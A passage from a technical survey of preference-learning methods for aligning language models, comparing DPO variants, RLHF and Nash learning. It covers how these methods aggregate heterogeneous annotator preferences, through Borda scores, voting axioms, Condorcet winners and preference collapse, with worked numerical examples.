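where w is the winner and l the loser. SimPO already uses a fixed margin. Their structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) makes the margin larger for responses with different meanings and smaller for near-synonyms, so that the model doesn't have to invent differences. The guarantee includes an extra error term for margins that the model cannot achieve.

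They trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 7,000 comparisons and measured how often it ranked held-out pairs correctly, averaging over five runs. The gains from SA-DPO were modest but consistent. For pairs with clearly different meanings, accuracy was 77.4% for DPO, 78.7% for SimPO and 79.8% for SA-DPO. For similar pairs, it was 72.7%, 73.3% and 74.6%. An automatic judge preferred SA-DPO's responses to DPO's 58.5% of the time.

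Adding a margin to the DPO loss also changes the reward difference it recovers. If 75% of annotators prefer A to B, DPO without a margin recovers the true difference of 1.10. With a margin of 1, the loss is lowest at 1.78, which would be the correct difference if 86% preferred A. A still ranks above B, but the policy moves further from π_ref than it would under the RLHF objective. A developer who wants the optimal policy under the KL penalty therefore has a reason to avoid margins, even if they improve ranking accuracy.

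### Experiments with DPO and reinforcement learning

Kim and colleagues ran several methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using prompts from UltraFeedback and the same reward model to judge responses during training. One method, REBEL, is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that fits changes in log-probability to differences in reward. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

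| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| DPO on fixed responses, 3 passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 39.8%, 43.2%, 45.4% |
| REBEL on fixed responses, 5 passes | 33.9% |
| On-policy REBEL, rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 40.8%, 43.0%, 43.8% |
| On-policy REBEL, round 5 | 42.9% |

New responses helped both methods, but they helped REBEL far more than DPO. After three rounds, on-policy DPO led on-policy REBEL by only 1.6 points, and the methods used different KL strengths, so this is weak evidence that DPO is better. Kim and colleagues attribute REBEL's later decline to its penalty, which keeps each policy close to the previous round's policy instead of the original one. Over many rounds, the policy can therefore drift towards always giving the response with the highest reward. A modified version that corrects for this was still improving in round 5, when it reached 44.1%.

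In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a Pythia model with about 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. On-policy DPO generated new responses in each of five rounds, while the other version made five passes over the responses from the first round. Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO improved win rate and reward much more, while the version with fixed responses stopped improving early and began to get worse after the first pass. In both experiments a reward model supplied the labels, so on-policy DPO lost one of DPO's original advantages, that it doesn't need a separate reward model.

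Neither experiment included PPO, the algorithm that standard RLHF uses. The main comparisons with PPO are older, and their results disagree. DPO did better in Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 film-review experiment. According to Shi and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that PPO consistently beat DPO on benchmarks once they used large batches, normalised the training signal and updated the reference model gradually. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which PPO, given a good reward model, beat DPO on models from the Tülu 2 family.

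Shi and colleagues attribute the 2023 result to a weak reward model, which would fit their theory. This cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward. In theory, reinforcement learning with the true reward finds the best policy in the class, so PPO must have failed to find it. The later success of better-tuned PPO also suggests that poor optimisation was a cause. The theorems in this area mostly assume exact optimisation, but in practice tuning can decide which method performs better.

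## What does DPO learn when people disagree?

DPO and two-stage RLHF both assume that a single reward explains every annotator's choices. Suppose instead that there are several types of user, each with its own reward, and that each type chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. The preference probability is then an average over types:

P(y ≻ y') = Σ share(u) · σ(r_u(y) − r_u(y')),

where r_u is the reward of type u. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this set-up to work out what DPO converges to.

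### The average of sigmoids

Suppose half of the users value the full email draft, A, 4 units above the two-line draft, B, and the other half value B 1 unit above A. The first half choose A 98% of the time and the second half 27%, so P(A ≻ B) is 0.63. Under Bradley–Terry, a single pair of scores gives this probability if A's score is 0.51 higher than B's. But the users' average reward gap is 1.5, which would give a probability of 0.82.

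The two differ because σ flattens out. A user who gains 4 units from A chooses it 98% of the time, and one who gains 8 chooses it 99.97% of the time. Doubling the gain therefore raises the average reward considerably but barely changes how often the user chooses A.

With three or more responses, there may be no scores that match all the probabilities. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally common types have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4 for the same three responses. In the combined data, the log-odds are 1.00 for the second response over the first and 1.42 for the third over the second. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds for the third over the first would be the sum, 2.42, but they are actually 2.40. The misfit is tiny, but it occurs even though both types rank the responses in the same order.

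Shirali and colleagues argue that a policy for the whole population should maximise the average reward. A user's comparisons determine that user's rewards only up to an added constant, so adding 5 to all of one user's rewards should not change the combined ranking. They prove that if a response's combined score depends only on the users' rewards for it, then under mild conditions only weighted averages meet this requirement. Maximising the reward of the worst-off user does not. Suppose one response has rewards of 3 for the first user and 1 for the second, and another has a reward of 2 for both. This rule picks the second response, but adding 5 to the second user's rewards makes it pick the first.

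The average has its own problem because, under Bradley–Terry, a reward combines how much a user cares with choice sharpness, b, which is how strongly differences in utility affect the user's choices. A careful annotator who always picks the slightly better response therefore has larger rewards than a careless one with the same utilities, and counts for more in the average.

### Why the implicit reward follows the Borda score

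The Borda score of a response is the chance that it beats an alternative drawn from the distribution D that supplied the comparisons:

B(y) = E[P(y ≻ y')], with y' drawn from D.

The Borda score takes its name from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a fitted Bradley–Terry score ranks responses by Borda score. Shirali and colleagues adapt the proof to DPO. The adapted proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a policy that can take any form, and pairs whose two responses are drawn independently from D.

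At the minimum of DPO's loss, a small change in the implicit reward r̂(y) of any response leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every y,

E[σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y'))] = E[P(y ≻ y')] = B(y).

The fitted model therefore gets each response's average win rate right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. The left-hand side depends on y only through r̂(y) and increases with it, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher implicit reward.

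The same equation holds for a separate reward model, with r in place of r̂, so removing the reward model does not remove the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also include a penalty on large scores, which ensures that a best fit exists when some preferences are unanimous. The penalty adds another increasing term to the left-hand side, so the ranking still follows the Borda score. If IPO's opponents come from D, it maximises the Borda score directly, so it ranks responses in the same order as DPO but with different gaps between them.

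The result concerns the implicit reward, not the policy's probabilities. If π_ref rarely gives the response with the highest Borda score, the trained policy may still give another response more often.

The three emails can show how the Borda order differs from the majority order. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. The majority then prefers A to each of the others. With uniform sampling, and counting a response as tied with itself, the Borda scores are 0.57 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.30 for C. B scores highest because every annotator prefers it to C, while only 60% prefer A to C. DPO therefore puts B first, and its implicit rewards imply that B beats A 58% of the time, although only 40% of annotators prefer B to A.

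### When the Borda score and the average reward agree

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when users choose without error, a response's Borda score is its average percentile across users. Each user contributes the share of alternatives they rank below the response, so a user who finds it slightly better than all the others contributes as much as one who finds it far better.

They illustrate this with an assistant that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The few low-income customers would benefit greatly from the information. Mentioning the grant would therefore give higher average utility, but leaving it out would win most comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that catering to whoever feels most strongly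 could be dangerous.

They also prove that the fitted score ranks responses by average utility if disagreement resembles noise, meaning that the deviations of users' utilities from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each, with a mild condition on its shape. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because opinions vary much more about one response than about the others. DPO can fail to rank responses by average utility even when every majority agrees with that ranking. In the 60/40 example, if the larger group gives A, B and C utilities of 10, 1 and 0, and the smaller group gives them 0, 2 and 1, the averages are 6.0, 1.4 and 0.4. A majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, but DPO still puts B first.

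The Borda score also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose the 40% actually rank the responses B, A, C. If everyone is honest, A comes first with a Borda score of 0.70 to B's 0.63. If the 40% pretend to prefer C to A, the data match the 60/40 example and B comes first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied a real dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness data, one on the harmlessness data, and one on both. They then had the models score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. Combining the data therefore balanced the two objectives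 in a compromise that nobody had chosen. This experiment doesn't test the Borda theorem closely, because the models had to generalise to new prompts.

### Medium-length summaries

Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can favour a response that no type of user strongly favours. In their example, three equally common types judge summaries by length.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who like long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
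| Users who like short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Users who slightly prefer medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda score (uniform sampling) | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda score. Two of the types prefer them to short summaries 73% of the time, and the type that likes short summaries prefers them 5% of the time, for an average of 50.3%. The average against long summaries is the same.

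It would take about 95,000 comparisons of medium with short to distinguish 50.3% from an even split at 95% confidence. With less data, chance could easily put another length first. Medium's win rate is higher when people choose more consistently. It rises to 59% if every user's choice sharpness doubles, and to two thirds if users never make mistakes.

Even with the small margin, DPO's policy is far from optimal for the average reward. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, it gives medium summaries 36% of the time, whereas the optimal policy gives them 2% of the time.

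The Bradley–Terry model fits this population perfectly. Scores of 0.013 for medium and 0 for the other two reproduce all three probabilities, so the cycle sum is zero and there is no excess loss. A developer who checked only the model's fit to the comparisons would see nothing wrong.

### Dependence on which responses annotators see

When Bradley–Terry doesn't hold, the mix of comparisons, D, affects what DPO learns even with a flexible policy and unlimited data, because the Borda score is defined in terms of D.

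Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types. The first type gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, at 5.0, and beats the first in 50.2% of comparisons. But the first response beats the third 57% of the time, while the second does so only 52% of the time, so the first gains on the second as the third appears more often. If D gives the first two responses equal shares, the first moves ahead of the second when the third's share exceeds about 0.037.

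This example is fragile because the first two responses are almost tied. The 60/40 example shows that the ranking can also change when the majority is clear. If A and B have equal shares of the sampled responses in that example, DPO ranks B above A when C makes up more than 20% of the sample, and A above B when C makes up less. A developer could cross this threshold just by changing the model that generates the candidate responses.

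How sharp users' choices are can have a similar effect. With uniform sampling, DPO ranks the first of Shirali and colleagues' three responses above the second. If every user's choices become half as sharp, the order reverses, even though their underlying preferences stay the same.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

The Borda result no longer applies if developers pair responses in other ways, such as matching the best of several samples with the worst, because each response is then compared with a different set of alternatives. A response preferred in 90% of comparisons with weak alternatives may deserve a lower score than one preferred in 60% of comparisons with strong ones.

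Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, however developers choose the pairs, fitting finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true probabilities in KL divergence, giving more weight to pairs that annotators compare more often. Gopalan and colleagues found the same kind of weighted projection for policies with too few parameters. Here the error remains even when the policy is fully flexible, because no scores match the true probabilities.

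In the 60/40 example, A beats each rival 60% of the time, and B always beats C. DPO can't fit all three win rates exactly. It ranks B first if annotators compare all pairs equally often, but A first if they compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that a Bradley–Terry model can fit a dataset exactly if, for each prompt, the data-generating process independently draws the winner from a distribution p₊ and the loser from a distribution p₋. The score of a response y is then log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). Conversely, any preference probabilities that follow Bradley–Terry could have come from such a process.

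A developer can create data of this kind without collecting anyone's preferences, by always labelling a strong model's response as the winner over a weak model's. Suppose the strong model gives A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the weak model gives them with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. The scores are then 0.92, 0 and −0.92. These scores fit the data perfectly, but they measure only how much more or less likely the strong model is than the weak model to produce each response.

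### A survey question about electric vehicles

Shirali and colleagues looked for these effects in real opinions, using surveys by the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next vehicle purchase. The researchers divided respondents by political leaning into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and others (7%). They then estimated a reward for each answer in each group, assuming that the share of a group choosing an answer is proportional to the exponential of that answer's reward in the group.

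With uniform sampling, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it second or third. The answer with the highest average reward was "not at all likely", which Republicans ranked first and the unaffiliated group ranked second. Moving 20% of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change which one had the highest Borda score.

The researchers chose this question as an illustration and report that the two rankings agree for most questions. Changing the sampling distribution could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions from 19 surveys (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%). For half of the 306 questions whose ranking could change, moving less than 23% of the probability was enough to change it.

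These figures depend heavily on how the researchers estimated the rewards. Each person gave one answer, so the surveys don't directly measure how strongly anyone felt. The researchers inferred that from how popular each answer was within a group. If 10% of a group choose one answer and 1% choose another, the two answers' rewards differ by 2.3, whether the group opposes the second mildly or fiercely. The surveys also asked people about themselves, and people may be more or less divided over a chatbot's responses than over those questions.

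### Anonymous comparisons do not reveal the average reward

Populations with different average rewards can produce identical comparisons, so a better loss function is not enough to recover the average from them.

Suppose every user in one population is indifferent between A and B. In a second population, a quarter of users gain 4 units of reward from A and the rest lose about 0.67. Those who gain choose A 98% of the time and those who lose choose it 34% of the time, so P(A ≻ B) = 0.25 × 0.98 + 0.75 × 0.34 = 0.50. In a third population, a quarter lose 4 units and the rest gain about 0.67, which also gives 0.50. The average gain from A is 0 in the first population, about 0.5 in the second and about −0.5 in the third. If each comparison comes from a new, anonymous user, the three datasets have the same distribution, so no algorithm can tell from them which response has the higher average reward.

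Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this result for users who choose without error. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any model in which the choice probability varies continuously with the difference in rewards. Their proof shows that the problem also arises without exact ties. If we multiply everyone's rewards in any population by 100 and add enough indifferent users that the original ones make up only 1%, the average reward stays the same, but each response wins close to half the comparisons. For example, if 1% of users gain 50 units from A and the rest are indifferent, the average gain is 0.5 and P(A ≻ B) is only 0.505. Larger multipliers bring the probability as close to 0.5 as we like, so no fixed number of comparisons guarantees finding the better response more often than guessing would.

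The result applies to every method that uses only anonymous comparisons, including IPO and Nash learning. To estimate the average reward, a developer needs further assumptions about how people differ or data that link several choices to the same person.

### Voting axioms for fitted scores

We can also judge a fitted score by whether it agrees with clear preferences in the data. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern et al., 2024) tests two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response scores higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, the scores produce that ranking.

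A flexible score satisfies the first requirement if the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from D. If every user gives A a higher reward than B, then A does at least as well as B against any third response and wins more than half of their direct comparisons, so A has the higher Borda score. A flexible score can still violate the second requirement. In the 60/40 example, majorities rank the responses A, B, C, but the fitted scores rank them B, A, C.

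Ge and colleagues study the case where both the users' rewards and the fitted reward are linear in fixed features of the responses. They prove that a reward fitted with any of a broad class of convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, can then violate both Pareto optimality and majority consistency. Changing the loss to use only the majority's choice in each pair restores majority consistency, but they show that no linear rule that uses only majority preferences can guarantee Pareto optimality. They also give a different kind of rule, adapted from voting theory, that satisfies both.

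A fitted score can contradict a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute this to a limit on the size of the weights. Suppose two numbers describe each response, and the score is a weighted sum of them, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Response X is at (1, 0), Y at (0, 0) and Z at (−0.1, 0.1). A single annotator has weights proportional to 0.5 and 1, which give X, Y and Z values of 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the annotator ranks them X, Z, Y. X differs from the other two mainly in the first number, and those two comparisons affect the loss most. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on the first number, with weights of about 0.998 and 0.055. Z then scores about −0.09, below Y's score of 0, although the only annotator prefers Z to Y.

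Disagreement among annotators can have the same effect as such a budget, even when real training doesn't impose one explicitly. When they disagree about a pair, a large gap between the two responses' scores incurs a heavy loss on the labels it contradicts, so the fit keeps the weights small.

A larger reward model does not remove the problem in the worst case. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, given suitable limits on the network's parameters. Their construction needs more responses as the model grows, and for polynomials of degree 10 it uses 112 carefully placed responses. No fixed model of these kinds therefore guarantees Pareto optimality on every dataset. The theorem does not show that failures are common, and a sufficiently rich model could still fit any particular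 finite set of responses.

### Repairs to the data

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual kind of loss but change the comparisons. They describe each comparison by the difference between the two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. The fitted linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality for every possible comparison, including those missing from the data, if the directions are spread uniformly, all lengths are equal, and at least two users have different directions of preference.

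The proof relies on symmetry. For fitted weights of a given size, each user's loss depends only on the angle between those weights and the user's own, and a smaller angle means a smaller loss. If the fitted weights contradict a unanimous preference, turning them towards that preference reduces their angle with every user's weights. This lowers every user's loss, so the original weights were not optimal.

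Developers can make the lengths equal by rescaling the differences during training. Uniform directions are harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Both conditions matter, since Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto optimality can fail when the lengths vary, even if the directions are uniform. They also prove that majority consistency can fail even when both conditions hold, although Dong and colleagues credit their paper with enforcing it.

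Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this failure is a defect. If 51% of users want one direction and 49% want another, majority consistency requires the reward to follow the 51% entirely, and to switch completely if 2% of users change sides. In many applications, a compromise may be better. They consider Pareto optimality most relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because large groups of people are rarely unanimous.

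*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) replaces the loss with linear programs, which search for scores that satisfy linear constraints. Any solution of its first program satisfies Pareto optimality and majority consistency. Its second program adds Condorcet consistency, which requires a Condorcet winner to come first. Majority consistency does not imply this. If three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all, no ranking agrees with every majority, so majority consistency requires nothing, but Condorcet consistency still requires the fourth response to come first.

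Another reply is that the failures may depend on an unrealistic assumption about the data. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF satisfies majority and Condorcet consistency if a single annotator labels each pair. This is easy to see when the score is flexible and the labels contain no cycle. Each pair's only label determines its majority, so we can order the scores to match every label and bring the loss as close to zero as we like by widening the gaps between them.

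But each pair here has only one label, so the majority that the score matches is a single annotator's choice. If a different, randomly drawn annotator labels each pair in the 60/40 example, the labels reproduce the population's majority ranking, A, B, C, only 36% of the time. They put B first 40% of the time and form a cycle the remaining 24%. A neural network also learns from many similar prompts at once, which in effect gives it several labels for similar pairs, so its scores are likely to move back towards the Borda ranking.

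## What does Nash learning aim at, and what does its solution guarantee?

DPO, IPO and two-stage RLHF favour responses that do well against the alternatives in the data, so changing those alternatives can change which responses they favour. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) aims to find a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time, on average, over those of any other policy.

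### The game and its value

The win rate of a policy π over a policy π' is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers a response from π to a response from π':

P(π ≻ π') = Σ π(y) · π'(y') · P(y ≻ y'),

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. With many prompts we average over them, but a policy that can take any form can treat each prompt separately. Munos and colleagues look for the policy that solves

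max_π min_π' P(π ≻ π').

The inner step finds the opponent π' that does best against π. The outer step picks the π that does best against its strongest opponent. This is a game in which one player receives P(π ≻ π') and the other receives 1 − P(π ≻ π'). In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to another policy.

No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half, because the opponent can copy it. A player who sees the opponent's policy before choosing their own can get exactly one half by copying it. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that, with finitely many responses, a player who can randomise can guarantee just as much when choosing first. The value of the game is therefore 1/2, and some policy wins at least half the time against every opponent.

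A policy π is a solution exactly when P(π ≻ y) is at least one half for every response y. Opponents that mix several responses don't need a separate check, because a mixed opponent's result is an average over its responses and so cannot be better than the result of the best one.

Halpern and colleagues write the same game in terms of majority margins. The margin of y over y' is P(y ≻ y') − P(y' ≻ y), so a 55% to 45% majority has a margin of 0.1. Switching from probabilities to margins only shifts and rescales the payoffs, so the solutions are exactly the maximal lotteries of voting theory. There is usually only one, but ties can produce several. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* cites a 2020 result by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting system satisfying Arrow's axioms, which conflict when the outcome must be a single ranking.

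### Solving a cycle by hand

Suppose response 1 beats response 2 by a margin a, 2 beats 3 by b, and 3 beats 1 by c. A solution must use all three responses. A mixture of only 1 and 2, for example, would lose to response 1, and a policy that always gave 1 would lose to 3.

The solution must also break even against each response. It can't lose to any of them, and if it beat one that it sometimes gives, it would beat itself on average. With probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, breaking even means

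- against response 1: c·p₃ = a·p₂
- against response 2: a·p₁ = b·p₃
- against response 3: b·p₂ = c·p₁

These equations give p₁ : p₂ : p₃ = b : c : a, so each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

In the email example, if A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 65% (margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3), the solution is a policy that gives A with probability 1/3, B, the two-line draft, with probability 1/2, and C with probability 1/6. Its win rate against A is 1/3 × 0.50 + 1/2 × 0.45 + 1/6 × 0.65 = 0.50, and it also breaks even against B and C.

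C wins by the largest margin in any pairing but gets the smallest probability. B gets the largest because it is the only response that beats C, and without B the policy would often lose to C. Average win rates don't reflect this difference. Under uniform sampling, B and C both have an average win rate of 0.517, so a Bradley–Terry fit would give them equal scores.

### Condorcet winners and the Smith set

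If there is a Condorcet winner, the solution always outputs it. A policy that sometimes outputs another response has a win rate of one half against the winner when it outputs the winner and a lower one when it doesn't, so its overall win rate against the winner is below one half. NLHF is therefore Condorcet consistent, as Liu and colleagues prove under the assumption that no two responses are tied.

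The Nash solution always gives the Condorcet winner, but DPO does not. In the example where 60% of annotators rank the emails A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the Condorcet winner is A, but DPO puts B first. Liu and colleagues use a five-labeler version of this example to show that RLHF is not Condorcet consistent.

They also prove the converse, that the solution always mixes responses when there is no Condorcet winner and there are no ties. If the solution gave only one response, that response could not lose to any other, so without ties it would be a Condorcet winner. The mixture contains at least three responses, because if it had only two, the one preferred over the other would beat the mixture.

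A preference cycle doesn't always make the Nash solution a mix of responses. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, so the solution always gives the fourth.

The Smith set covers the cases without a Condorcet winner. It is the smallest non-empty set of responses whose members each beat every response outside the set. It contains only the Condorcet winner if there is one, and all three responses in the three-way cycle. Liu and colleagues, who call it the Condorcet winning set, prove that the Nash solution never gives a response from outside it. This property is known as Smith consistency.

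This is because a policy that sometimes gives responses outside the set loses to an opponent that copies only its responses inside the set. The policy's inside responses break even with the opponent's on average, and its outside responses lose. If all of the policy's responses are outside the set, it loses to any response in the set.

The solution may leave out some members of the Smith set. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while a fourth response, D, beats A but loses to B and C, and every majority is two thirds. All four are in the Smith set, since A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. An equal mixture of A, B and C beats D 56% of the time, so the solution never produces D.

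When every annotator has a ranking, the solution also avoids any response y' that everyone ranks below some other response y. Against every opponent, y does at least as well as y', and it does strictly better against y', so a policy that replaced y' with y would beat the original. Ge and colleagues proved that fitted linear rewards do not guarantee this.

All these guarantees describe the game without a KL penalty. In practice, both players pay a penalty of β times their divergence from π_ref. Munos and colleagues prove that this version has a unique equilibrium, which satisfies

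π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/β).

The regularized Nash policy has the same form as the optimal RLHF policy, with the win rate against the policy itself in place of the reward. Every response that π_ref can give keeps some probability, so the guarantees hold only approximately. In the 60/40 example with a uniform reference policy, the Condorcet winner A gets 64% of the probability at β = 0.1 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.01.

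### How often is there a Condorcet winner?

Liu and colleagues also study how likely a Condorcet winner is when m labelers rank n responses independently under the Luce model, with all weights between two fixed positive limits. For a fixed m of at least 3, and up to logarithmic factors, the probability shrinks like

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. The exponent is −1/2 for three labelers, −2/3 for five and −1 for any even number. Lisa Sauermann had already found the exact rate for odd panels with uniformly random rankings in 2022. The new result extends it to unequal weights, and the probability still tends to zero if a minority of the labelers rank the responses in any way they like, independently of the others.

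A rough calculation for three labelers who rank n responses at random shows where the exponent comes from. A response fails to be a Condorcet winner if two labelers both rank the same rival above it. If each labeler ranks k responses above it, two of these lists share about k²/n responses, so k can be at most around √n for the response to win. The chance of ranking that high is about 1/√n for each labeler and n^(−3/2) for all three. Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the probability that a Condorcet winner exists is about n^(−1/2).

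Going from 100 responses to 10,000 makes a Condorcet winner only about ten times less likely, whereas the chance of having no cycles falls exponentially. Like the theorem on cycles, this one applies to a fixed panel. But under the Luce model with distinct weights, an unlimited population always has a Condorcet winner.

### Does mixing protect minorities?

Liu and colleagues present these results as a way to preserve minority preferences without explicit regularisation. Munos and colleagues also argue that the Nash solution suits diverse preferences better. In their example, three almost equally common types of people each care about only one pair of responses, and their preferences together form a cycle. A tiny change in the types' shares switches the RLHF solution from always giving one response to always giving another, while the Nash probabilities stay close to one third each.

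If there are only two answers and 51% of annotators prefer the first, that answer is a Condorcet winner, so the unregularised Nash solution always gives it. The other 49% never get the answer they prefer. A policy that maximises a reward would have the same result. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that drawing extra samples from the Nash policy does not guarantee eventually satisfying every user.

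Even when the solution mixes, its probabilities need not resemble the sizes of the groups. Suppose the three groups in the Condorcet cycle have different sizes. The first ranks the emails A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. The formula for the cycle gives these solutions:

| Group sizes (favourites A, B, C) | Nash probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
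| 40%, 35%, 25% | 50%, 20%, 30% |
| 49%, 26%, 25% | 50%, 2%, 48% |
| 51%, 25%, 24% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

In the third row, the groups that favour B and C are almost the same size, but C gets 48% and B gets 2% because C narrowly beats A, while B loses to A by a wide margin. In the last row, the first group has a majority, so the options favoured by the other 49% get no probability. The solution changes smoothly while the cycle exists, then jumps when the cycle disappears.

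The probability theorem adds little support for minorities, because a mixture from a small panel may reflect who happened to be on it. Mixing prevents a rival from exploiting the policy, and any benefit to a minority is a side effect.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the same 51-to-49 split to criticise RLHF. A model that maximises reward with no penalty always produces the majority answer, even if the reward is perfectly accurate. They use the term "preference collapse" for the near-total loss of minority preferences.

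A KL penalty prevents complete collapse, but the result depends on β. For the 51-to-49 split and a uniform reference policy, the first answer has these probabilities:

| β | RLHF | NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 73% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 100% |

NLHF is closer to an even split at each β, mainly because win rates differ less than log-odds, as with IPO.

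The result also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy gives the majority's choice only 10% of the time, RLHF with β = 1 also gives it about 10% of the time. If the reference policy has already collapsed to one answer, the KL penalty keeps the trained policy there. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence does not remove this bias. Stopping training early doesn't fully remove it either, because the policy is still moving towards a biased target.

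Their remedy keeps the reward but changes the target to

π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y')),

which they call the preference-matching policy. Under the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry to choices among many options, π*(y) is the probability that someone would choose y from the full set. With a 51-to-49 split, the policy gives the first answer 51% of the time.

To find a suitable regulariser, suppose we add a term R(π(y)) to the reward and maximise Σ π(y) · [r(y) + R(π(y))]. At the optimum, r(y) + R(π(y)) + π(y)R'(π(y)) must be the same for every response. If the optimum is π*, then r(y) is log π(y) plus a constant, so

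R(π) + πR'(π) = −log π + constant.

The left-hand side is the derivative of πR(π). Integrating gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The last two terms add only a constant to the objective, so −log π is essentially the only choice. The objective becomes the expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, which measures how varied its answers are. This is equivalent to RLHF with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, so there is no β to tune and no reference policy to choose.

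The plain version worked badly on real text. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts text poorly. High perplexity here indicates unnatural output. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity was 2,344 after training with the plain version and about 7 after standard RLHF. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 7.2 and 5.5.

They suspect the cause is the huge number of meaningless responses. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 2.5 billion two-token responses. If each meaningless response scored 10 units below a good answer, it would be 0.00005 times as likely as that answer, but together they would be about 100,000 times as likely. A modified version matches preferences only among meaningful responses and heavily penalises the rest. Compared with standard RLHF, it cut the KL divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to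 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

Preference matching relies on a score, so it has the same errors as a Bradley–Terry fit when preferences are cyclic or mixed. If a 75% preference reflects careless choices instead of real disagreement, the policy will reproduce those careless choices. Xiao and colleagues recommend preference matching only for prompts without a single correct answer.

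The target also depends on how many wordings each answer has. In the 51-to-49 example, adding a second wording of the first answer raises that answer's total probability from 51% to 68%. Maximal lotteries avoid this problem because duplicating a response does not affect them.

### Changing the payoff

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied whether the Nash solution could match preferences too if the game's payoff were Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) instead of P(y ≻ y'). (This is a different group from the Shi and colleagues who compared DPO with RLHF.) The idea resembles ΨPO, except that the opponent can adapt. The table gives the conditions they found, assuming no ties. The second and third also assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2.

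| Guarantee | Condition on Ψ | Payoffs that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t > 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 | t, log-odds, t², √t |
| Condorcet consistency, and mixing whenever there is no Condorcet winner | Also Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for all t | t, log-odds, t² |
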